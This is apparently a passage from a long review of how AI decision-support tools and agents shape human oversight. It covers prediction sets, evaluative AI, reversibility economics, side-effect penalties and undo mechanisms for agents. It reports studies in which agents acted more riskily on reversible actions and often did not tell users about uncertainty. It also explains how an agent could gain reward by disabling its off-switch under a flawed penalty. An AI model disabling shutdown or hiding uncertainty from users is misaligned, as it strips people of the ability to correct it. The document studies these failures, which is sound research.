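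Later results are mixed. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident but more prone to anchoring. Answering before seeing the AI's advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But radiologists who judged X-rays first made less use of the AI's advice even when the AI was more accurate than they were, and in one later trial cognitive forcing failed altogether.

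Buijsman and colleagues would change how work is divided between the person and the AI, as well as the order. They argue that people do badly when their main job is to correct an AI, because errors are rare and hard to see. They cite a study in which consultants did 23% worse at solving problems when a language model wrote the first draft of their report than when they wrote it themselves. The more drivers trust a self-driving car, the more slowly they react, but this does not happen when they do the driving and the car only adjusts the resistance of the pedal and wheel.

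One example is breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. Researchers replaced one of them with an AI that worked independently, and either reader could send a patient for further tests. This saved work and made cancer detection more reliable. The radiologist also kept her skills, because she read every scan without help. But she could not clear a patient whom the AI had flagged, so she did not have the final decision.

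### One verdict or a case for each option

Most decision-support software recommends an answer and then explains why that answer is right. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls this "recommend and defend" and argues that tools for reasoning should stop short of a conclusion. The computer scientist Tim Miller had proposed such an alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person puts forward a hypothesis and the system supplies evidence for and against it, without necessarily giving a verdict. The urologist might suspect that a tumour has grown beyond the prostate and ask for the evidence on both sides. She could then do the same for the opposite hypothesis.

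One way to measure such evidence is the weight of evidence, which Le and colleagues used. For a hypothesis h and a finding x,

weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a shadow on the scan appears in 60% of men whose cancer has spread beyond the prostate and in 15% of the others. Its weight is log 4, or about 1.4. If a blood result is half as common in men whose cancer has spread as in the others, its weight is log ½, or about −0.7. If the two findings are independent, their weights add up to about 0.7, which doubles the odds that the cancer has spread. The person can also discount a finding. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ignores dense hair in a picture of a mole, however much weight the software gives it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows this kind of evidence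 for each of several skin cancer diagnoses.

Le and colleagues asked laypeople to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices without a prediction. The third group was more accurate than the first and followed fewer wrong predictions, although it rejected slightly more correct ones. Hiding the prediction was not enough by itself, because the second group, which saw evidence about only one price, rejected significantly more correct predictions than the third.

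Participants who saw all the evidence relied on it more than on their own background knowledge. This helps if the evidence is complete. If the software has missed the family doctor's letter, the case for surveillance will leave it out too. The AI also gives no explicit verdict, but anyone can add up the weights and see which price it favours.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a similar design on 290 people with word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants judged whether a given theme was present. They worked without AI, with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, or with tools for exploring the evidence and no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people demanded before they accepted a theme, using the criterion from signal detection theory,

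c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ],

where H is the share of real themes they accepted, F is the share of false themes they accepted, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A c of zero is neutral, and a higher c means that people demand more evidence. Without AI, c was about 1.16. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19, while the evidence tools lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. People who knew more about such puzzles told real themes from false ones better, but they were no less affected.

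The participants were very cautious to begin with, so recommendations moved them closer to neutral, though Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. Whether it is harmful depends on the task. A detective who needs less evidence to name a suspect will accuse more innocent people, but a doctor who needs less evidence to order a scan may miss fewer tumours. The advantage of evidence over recommendations is also uncertain, because the effects of 0.09 and 0.19 are not far apart given that each has a standard error of 0.06.

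Its main drawback is that it takes longer. Participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the evidence tools and 28.9 with a plain recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) accepts that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation, but considers the effort worthwhile when the stakes are fairly high and the person has time. Miller also thinks recommendations may remain the best choice for decisions at scale. The urologist could reasonably want a plain recommendation on when to repeat a blood test, but the case for each option before an operation.

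### Asking for the person's aims

Evidence can show whether a cancer has spread, but it can't determine how much a patient should mind a side effect of treatment such as incontinence. Software that ranks treatments has to weigh these side effects, and if it doesn't ask the patient how much they matter, it uses the vendor's weights. *Design Sketches* (2026), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, includes a briefing tool that starts with a short conversation about the decision and what matters to the user. The tool then researches the options and presents the best ones with their trade-offs, marking how confident it is in each point. If the user changes an assumption, it runs the analysis again.

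The patient does not need to give exact weights. Suppose the software scores surgery at 90 for controlling the cancer and 50 for preserving continence and sexual function, and scores surveillance at 80 and 90 on the same measures. If function gets a share w of the total weight, surgery scores 90 − 40w and surveillance 80 + 10w. The scores are equal at w = 0.2, so the software could tell the patient that surveillance comes out ahead if function makes up more than a fifth of what matters to him. He may find it much easier to say whether it does than to choose a number.

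The form of the software's question also affects how much the patient decides. Marking one aim in a menu as "recommended" is another nudge, and a patient in a hurry will probably accept that aim. An open question such as "What would you find hardest to live with?" leaves more to the patient, but it takes longer to answer and the software may misinterpret the reply. No question can reveal settled priorities in a patient who has none yet, so the urologist should be able to return to the answer after the patient has heard about the treatments.

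Forethought's tool would also read the user's email for context, so it could ask fewer questions but would need access to a great deal of private information. Forethought has not tested whether people who use such a tool make choices they are happier with later. It expects AI to find nuanced cases harder than standard ones, and people most need help with the nuanced cases.

### Explanations and warnings

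The evidence that explanations help people notice bad advice is weak. Buijsman and colleagues cite experiments in which popular explanation techniques did not make people better at rejecting wrong outputs, accepting right ones or predicting what the system would do next. According to Le and colleagues, explanations tend to make people accept more recommendations, whether correct or not. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. In line with this, Benk and Miller found that recommendations with explanations and signs of uncertainty lowered people's demand for evidence by 0.34, more than any other design they tested.

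These findings concern explanations that defend a recommendation. Buijsman and colleagues would rather give people defeaters, information that counts against relying on an output. A defeater may give a reason to doubt the system in a particular case, such as a warning that the patient is very different from those in the training data, or it may support another conclusion. For example, NarxCare's addiction scores take in every medicine a patient has bought, including painkillers for pets. A note that a prescription came from a vet would give the doctor an innocent explanation for a high score.

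Whether such warnings work depends on how selective they are. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and a warning appears in 6 of those 10 but also in 18 of the 90 cases where the software is right. The warnings are informative, since the software is wrong in 25% of the cases with a warning and only about 5% of those without one. But 18 of the 24 warnings are false alarms, and a urologist who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop checking. Buijsman and colleagues expect defeaters to improve people's judgment but acknowledge that evidence for this is still lacking.

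### Where to put the friction

Friction is anything in a design that makes an action slower or harder. Software companies usually try to remove it, but Buijsman and colleagues recommend some friction to protect people from changes in their values that they do not notice. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. The writers were more likely to take that side, both in their posts and when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted that opinion. Making writers pause to state their own view might help, though nobody has yet shown that it would prevent such shifts.

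The effect of friction depends on which action it slows down. Piumsomboon describes a calendar that highlights recovery weeks and asks for confirmation before the user overrides a rest day. If the user planned the rest days, the pause protects their own earlier decision. If an AI planned them, the pause makes its suggestion harder to reject. In the experiment with emissions data, people had to type a number only when they flagged an error, so the friction favoured acceptance. A hospital creates the same problem if urologists can accept a ranking with one click but must write a justification to override it. It could instead ask for a one-line reason in both cases. At a minute each for thirty patients a day, that would take half an hour, so it makes sense to reserve the question for operations and other choices that are hard to undo.

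*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied friction at the point where an AI system shows a plan and the user approves it, a step that AI agents have made common. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before deciding, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some to consider what would change if a key step were different, and some to do both, while a control group did neither.

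Participants who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than those who answered what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than the control group. Doing both was no better. Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but their data give limited support for this. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those questions were associated with lower accuracy than no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most flawed drafts.

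### Prediction sets

Some designs go beyond friction and confine the person to a shortlist. The cut-off for such a list is often arbitrary, as it was for the urologist's software. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cut-off so that the list leaves out the true answer no more often than a chosen rate, α. It requires a question with a right answer, such as the grade of a tumour from 1 to 5, which pathologists read from tissue samples. With α at 10%, it works like this:

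1. **Score the candidate answers.** The software gives each grade a probability. The grade's score is 1 minus that probability, so a low score means a good fit.
2. **Set a threshold on held-out data.** The designers take, say, 99 past cases that played no part in training and note the score that the software gives to the true grade in each. They sort these scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
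3. **Show the options that pass.** For a new patient, the software lists every grade with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If it gives grade 2 a probability of 50%, grade 3 30%, grade 1 12%, grade 4 6% and grade 5 2%, the pathologist sees grades 2 and 3.

With m held-out cases, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest. The guarantee requires that the new patient come from the same population as the 99 others. The score of his true grade is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. Whenever it is, the list contains his true grade. The guarantee holds even if the software is poor, but the lists are longer.

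The guarantee is an average over patients. A list might include the true grade for 95% of common tumours but only 60% of rare ones, and the guarantee no longer holds if the hospital starts to see different patients. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that such a list does not show which options are more credible. Grades 2 and 3 look equal on the screen even if the software gives one a much higher probability. This withholds useful information but may reduce anchoring on the software's top choice.

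*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict version, in which people could choose only from the prediction set, with a lenient version, in which they could also click "Other" and name any category. The 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgments about which of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or clock, a distorted photograph belonged to. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the AI 84.8%. The strict version led to higher accuracy at every competitive setting of α.

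Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let p be the accuracy of confined people when the set contains the true answer, and q the accuracy of free people in the same cases. Let r be the chance that free people find the true answer when the set lacks it. Confinement gives better results if

(1 − α)(p − q) > αr.

Suppose the set misses the true answer 5% of the time, and people who may choose outside it then find the answer in half of those cases. This adds 2.5 percentage points to their overall accuracy. But they lose more than that if leaving sets that contain the answer lowers their accuracy in the other 95% of cases by about 3 points. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that, in the lenient version, people found the answer outside the set less often than they failed to choose it when it was inside. This doesn't fully explain the result, because people can also choose wrongly within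 the set, and confining them to it doesn't prevent that.

The participants were not experts, and their choices about the pictures had no consequences for anyone. A pathologist with thirty years' experience may be better at judging when to choose an option outside the shortlist. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that more freedom to override makes oversight better. If accuracy is all that matters, then in some tasks people should not be able to override the shortlist.

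Confining people to a set of options also causes errors that they would have avoided alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. They assume that narrowing the set never makes someone miss the true answer if the set still contains it. Under that assumption, the harm is the share of cases in which the person would be right alone but the set excludes the answer. Designers can estimate this share before anyone uses the system. If pathologists have graded 1,000 samples without help, and the set would have excluded their correct answer in 20, the estimated harm is 2%.

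In the photograph experiments, every setting that removed options caused some harm. The settings with the highest average accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so designers had to accept lower accuracy to stay within it. A patient whose pathologist saw the right grade but could not enter it has a stronger complaint than one whose pathologist made a mistake, even if the system helps more patients than it hurts. Straitouri and colleagues count all errors as equally harmful, but missing an aggressive tumour is worse than overrating a mild one.

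A person who must choose from a set of options has effective authority over only those options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) presents a way to adjust how much freedom a person has in tasks that involve a series of actions. At a setting of 1, every action is available. At 0, with little randomness in the selection, only the AI's top choice remains and the person has no agency. The user's authority therefore depends on a setting that the designer chooses and the user may never see.

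This trade may be acceptable for grading tumours, where the hospital can check the results and α has a clear meaning. It makes much less sense for choosing a treatment, because past records show which treatment each patient received but not whether it was right for him. A set calibrated on those records would contain what doctors usually chose and tend to drop unusual choices, such as the radioactive seeds, even for a patient whose priorities favoured them. The software can still offer a shortlist of treatments, but the urologist needs to be able to open the full list and choose from it.

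### What developers tell their models

A chatbot has no fixed screen layout, so how it presents options depends largely on its training and instructions. The same model can answer one question with a verdict and the next with a balanced list. Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking. It also treats any influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

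For the current period of AI development, the constitution also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI over its broader ethical judgment. Claude may object to being corrected or stopped, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. These rules protect people's power to stop an AI system, but a model could follow them all and still tell the urologist only about surgery.

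These documents state what developers want, but a model can behave differently. For example, Claude gave verdicts on users' partners in conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined. A ban on a model's own agenda also leaves open what happens when somebody else gives it one, as researchers did in the trial with randomly assigned leans. A tester could measure compliance by giving a model different hidden instructions about the same decision and counting how often its reply still includes the best case for each option.

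## How much protection does reversibility give?

The urologist will sometimes accept a bad suggestion, however well the hospital designs its screens. The harm depends partly on whether she can reverse the decision, so many oversight proposals give AI systems more freedom where actions are reversible. But people use "reversible" to describe several quite different situations, and being able to reverse an action protects people only if someone does it.

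### Restoring, compensating and getting back in practice

Suppose the hospital connects its software to the booking system. When the urologist signs for surgery, an AI agent reserves an operating theatre, cancels the patient's next blood test and emails him the plan. An hour later she finds the family doctor's letter and changes her mind. The agent releases the theatre, which fully undoes that step. It books a new blood test, but the first free appointment is three weeks later than the old one. It can't undo the email, because the patient has already read it to his wife.

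Releasing the theatre is a technical undo, which restores the earlier state. The new blood test is compensation, which makes up for an effect without removing it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person reversing the change must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The theatre booking fails the last condition if another surgeon has rearranged her list around it.

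Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0, for actions that only read data, to R4, which includes deliberately sending any content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete it later. They treat reversibility and severity separately because an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

Whether a decision can be reversed in practice also depends on cost, time and knowledge. Doctors can't look up the date when it becomes too late to move a patient from surveillance to surgery. A hospital may be able to restore any record from the past 30 days, but that does little for a doctor who discovers an error on day 40 and doesn't help one who never learns that the agent changed the record.

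### What a way back is worth

Economists began to put a value on reversibility when they studied the development of wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues preservation. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but it can't restore the valley after building one. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's worth, preserving it has extra value, even if the government doesn't mind risk.

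This is a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If nothing can be learned by waiting, the later decision is just as uncertain.

Suppose a hospital is considering whether to buy the ranking software outright. With probability 0.6 the software suits its patients and brings a gain of 100, in thousands of pounds. Otherwise the hospital loses 100. Committing now has an expected value of

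0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20.

The hospital could instead run a trial that costs 10 and reveals which case holds. If the software turns out to be unsuitable, the hospital removes it and ends up at 0, apart from the cost of the trial. The expected value is then

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50.

The trial is worth 30 more than the purchase. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes two measures that economists use here. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one has kept the option open. In the example it is 40, because the trial is worth 50 but would be worth only 10, the original gamble minus the cost, if the hospital learned nothing from it. The Dixit-Pindyck measure, from the investment literature, is the net value of keeping the option open, which is the 30.

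Both figures assume that a hospital with unsuitable software always removes it. In practice the doctors may have grown used to the software, the contract may renew itself, or the person who ran the trial may have left. Let r be the share of hospitals that remove the software among those that should. The trial is then worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (1 − r) × (−100) − 10 = 10 + 40r.

| Share that reverse when they should (r) | Value of the trial | Compared with committing (20) |
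|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Worse by 10 |
| 0.25 | 20 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 30 | Better by 10 |
| 1 | 50 | Better by 30 |

If r is below 0.25, the hospital would do better to commit at once, because it would be paying for a trial whose result it rarely acts on. In general, a trial that costs c is better than committing if r is greater than c / ((1 − p)L), where p is the chance of success and L is the loss after a failure. When trials are cheap and losses are large, a trial can be worthwhile even if the hospital seldom reverses a failed decision, but not if it never does.

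Reversing too often also reduces the value of a trial. If half of the hospitals with unsuitable software remove it, but so do a fifth of the hospitals with suitable software, the trial is worth 48 − 20 − 10 = 18, slightly less than committing blindly.

The prostate patient's case is harder because both choices can close off options. Surgery is irreversible, which favours waiting, but waiting may let the cancer spread. The OECD notes that costs and benefits can be irreversible on either side of a decision. Choosing the reversible option is therefore not always possible, and the urologist needs to know how likely surveillance is to reveal a dangerous cancer in time.

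### Exits that people leave unused

Pensions provide some of the best evidence on how much protection reversibility gives. When an American employer automatically enrols new staff in its pension plan, they can easily leave the plan or change their contributions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that many more employees took part under automatic enrolment. A substantial fraction also kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, although few employees hired before the change had chosen that combination.

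We cannot read r directly from the number who stay, because some of them may be right to stay. But so few earlier employees had picked the default rate and fund that many of those who kept them would probably have chosen something else if asked. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice. Both could affect a urologist whose order form opens with surgery selected. She can change it with one click, but she may leave it because she is busy or because she assumes that somebody had a medical reason for it. Easy refusal is therefore necessary for a nudge to be acceptable, but not sufficient.

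Inertia weakens over longer periods. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American pension plans and accounted for what later happened to the savings. Many employees opted out of automatic contribution increases. Employees also changed jobs often, sometimes before the employer's contributions were fully theirs, and withdrew a large share of their balances when they left. Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run.

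People therefore do use exits, but not necessarily the ones that would correct a mistake. An employee who never adjusts an unsuitable contribution rate may still withdraw the money when changing jobs, because the move forces a decision about it. A hospital could force a similar decision by having the software contract end after the trial unless somebody renews it. If nobody acted, the hospital would stop using the software. This raises r, but it also raises the chance that the hospital drops software that suits it.

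Being able to reverse a choice can also make people less happy with it. In an experiment reported in *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), Harvard students on a photography course printed two of their own pictures and gave one away. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, though only one asked to, while the others were told that their choice was final. After two or three days, the students who could not swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave away, than the students who could. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected the option to swap to make no difference.

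Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment with art posters, in which people chose a poster and only then learned whether they could exchange it. People who couldn't exchange their poster moved it up their ranking of nine posters by 0.71 of a place on average, while people who could exchange theirs showed no significant change. When Gilbert and Ebert described this procedure to 89 other students, 66.3% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange their poster.

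They attribute the result to people's habit of making the best of what they can't change. For example, an owner who can't return a small sports car thinks of it as a space capsule, while an owner who can return it keeps noticing how cramped it is. They add, without giving figures, that shops offer refunds because they know most dissatisfied customers will never ask for one.

These experiments were small, with 25 and 29 people in the main comparisons, and results about choosing posters may not apply to medical decisions about the prostate. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a review of the field, nevertheless describes the earlier research as unequivocal in finding that people were less satisfied and felt more regret after reversible decisions. *Keeping one's options open* found that decisions people could still change took up some of their working memory, which accounted for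 part of their regret. The effect may vary from person to person. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes a researcher's hypothesis that people who always search for the best option are more comfortable with reversible decisions than people who settle for a good one.

If keeping the choice open lowers the trial's value to the hospital by 5 through worry and distraction, the trial is worth 5 + 40r, and r must exceed 0.375 to make it worthwhile. But dissatisfaction can also be useful. On Gilbert and Ebert's account, people stop looking for faults in a choice once it is final, and an overseer's job is to look for faults. So a hospital may want its safety officer to remain uneasy about the software, even though it wants its patients to be at peace with a treatment.

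### Measuring the options an AI removes

Alignment researchers have tried to make AI systems preserve options without a list of everything they must not break. Their usual method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent, at each step,

task reward − β · d(s; s′),

where s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The deviation d measures how many options the agent has removed.

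They first define the reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y). It is 1 if the agent is already there and falls with the number of steps it needs, reaching 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is then the average loss across all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state y in S.

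One toy test of relative reachability uses a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push can be undone exactly, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the other side of the box. A simpler measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter route. Suppose for simplicity that there are ten possible states, and that the push to the right makes two of them unreachable while the push into the corner makes six unreachable. If distance doesn't count, relative reachability gives penalties of 0.2 and 0.6. With β = 10, the corner loses the agent 4 more points than the push to the right, which outweighs the 2 points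 lost on a two-step detour. In the experiments, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the safe route.

The choice of baseline can cause strange behaviour. In another toy case, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, the customer eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent solves this but causes another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and by simulating what would follow from each.

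Even this baseline fails when doing nothing is itself dangerous. If an agent driving a car stops steering on a winding road, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while it drives. Calculating the measure exactly also requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, which is impractical beyond small grids. The measure also gives every state equal weight, although people care much more about some than others.

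Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could get for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Rewards count for less the further off they are. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's adjusted reward is

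R(s, a) − λ · [Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Q_i(s, ∅)].

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals and could score 10, 6 and 4 on them after doing nothing. If pushing a box into a corner changes these scores to 10, 2 and 1, the total change is 7, or 0.35 of the original 20. A gentler push that leaves 10, 6 and 3 makes a total change of 1, or 0.05. Multiplying by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.23 for the corner push and 0.03 for the gentler one, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

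Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their grids. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that can still pursue arbitrary goals can usually also still pursue the one its designers intended. That matters if the designers specified the task incorrectly and want to correct it later.

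The formula penalises gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off would gain much future reward by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change also discourages useful ones.

The simplest version failed the off-switch test anyway. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step that the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Each later reward counts for 0.996 of the one before, so staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so doing nothing is worth 249 under the formula. The penalty for disabling the switch now is the difference, which is only 1. It would be about 250 if the formula compared disabling the switch with being shut down. A version that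 simulates several steps of inaction after each choice makes the right comparison. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method with a system that adjusts λ as it runs, using the statistical approach behind prediction sets, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

Both measures concern what the agent could reach or achieve by acting perfectly, which is equivalent to setting r at 1 in the hospital's trial. If the agent can restore a deleted record but the urologist cannot, the measures show almost no loss. They could usefully warn designers about irreversible actions, but they don't measure how likely a person is to discover a problem and reverse the action that caused it.

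### Undo for AI agents

This gap matters more with agents, because they act as well as advise. A reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes, but an agent's wrong action has effects outside the conversation, and an early one can limit later corrections.

In 2024, most systems still asked people to approve an agent's code or actions beforehand. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting the agent act first and having the person judge the result afterwards, which they called post-facto validation. They argued that people find it much easier to judge a result than to read code, though they did not test this on users. One of the two safeguards in their software, GoEx, was undo, for example by keeping a local copy of an email before deleting it. Storing every version of everything takes a lot of space, so they suggested grouping actions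 and saving the state only at certain points. Users could also require that a task either succeed completely or leave everything as it was.

The other safeguard, damage confinement, is for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The user limits what could go wrong, for instance by letting the agent read emails but not send them. Someone might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank account.

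Some later systems build on these ideas by taking snapshots. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's working context and its environment to the same earlier point, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. Others use transactions, which group steps and either keep or cancel them together. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, STRATUS, which has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

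The third approach, which dates back to 1987 work on databases, uses compensating actions. Engineers split a long job into steps and pair each step with another that counteracts it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this to agents. When a step fails, the system retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither option works, it goes backwards through its log, reversing dependent steps before the ones they depend on. If the hospital's agent had reserved a theatre and then an anaesthetist for the same slot, it would release the anaesthetist first.

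No mechanism of this kind can compensate for everything, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that designers classify actions in advance and require explicit authorisation for those that nothing can offset. The classification is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register covers 536 tools for agents. Of the 203 that do more than read data, it places 115 in the least reversible class. One of the two researchers rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. The reviewer agreed with the register on 75 and rated 67 as less reversible. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

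Undoing an agent's action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file from a snapshot recovered the original text but erased anything a colleague had added since. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created could also delete a row that someone else had entered in it, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Merging the versions worked when the two sets of changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. An hour after the agent acts, the hospital's record may contain a nurse's note as well as the agent's mistake, and restoring the last version could erase both.

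Agents are also poor at using the options they have for recovering from errors. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on simulated tasks, restored the situation just after each error, and let 12 models continue. They counted a recovery as complete only if the agent corrected the error without damaging anything else and finished the task. Where the task involved a live simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error. The best model recovered completely in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with instructions on how to repair the damage.

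Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 could not be fixed with the available tools, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. Even with guidance, 12 of the errors known to be fixable were never corrected by any model. In one of the three test environments, telling models that an error had occurred, or even where it was, made almost no difference, while repair instructions raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 attempts. GPT-6.1-sol, a strong model, did much better with such instructions, recovering from 13 of 18 fixable errors in telephone and banking tasks. Finishing a task was poor evidence that an agent had fixed its error. In another environment, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

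Agents may take more risks when an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete information, so that a second record might also match the user's request. In one version of the task, four of 13 agents acted more often when the action was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points. Acting first can be sensible if a mistake is easy to correct and somebody finds out about it. But in another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the uncertainty in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who isn't told has no reason to reverse the action, so r falls while agents take more risks.

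Better interfaces could keep people from mistaking a partial undo for a full one. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo window that previews which steps the system would restore and marks those it cannot. For the urologist, it would list the theatre as released, the blood test as rebooked three weeks late and the email as sent. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27, and reversal of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

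### What no undo reaches

Fixing a mistake doesn't make disclosed information private again. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a login check written by the coding agent of Lovable, a company whose software builds applications from descriptions. The check blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A developer can correct the check in minutes, but that doesn't remove the records from the computers of anyone who copied them.

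Harm to third parties is also difficult to reverse because they often don't know whom to ask. The patient's wife never used the hospital's agent. If she turns down a job because the email says her husband will need care after an operation in March, restoring his booking does not bring back the offer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that people who did not delegate anything to an agent cannot find the process for contesting an action unless somebody notifies them and gives them a way to identify the action. Compensation may still be possible, but the hospital would first have to learn of her loss.

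Withdrawing an AI suggestion can't undo the change it made to a person's beliefs, even when only one person is involved. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent's information and beliefs, which engineers can always roll back by cutting its context short, from its effects on the world, which they can reverse only in part. Nobody can roll back the beliefs of a urologist who has seen software rank surgery first. Even if the software withdraws the ranking after an hour, having seen it may influence how she reads the scans.

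The patient's attitude may have changed too. Gilbert and Ebert's students came to like what they believed was final, and a man told that he will have surgery may spend the next week finding reasons to be glad of it. If the hospital then offers him surveillance again, he may refuse for reasons he would not have had without the email. The hospital would protect him better if the agent held the email until the urologist had read the letters and confirmed the plan.

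## How are trust and the system corrected after errors?

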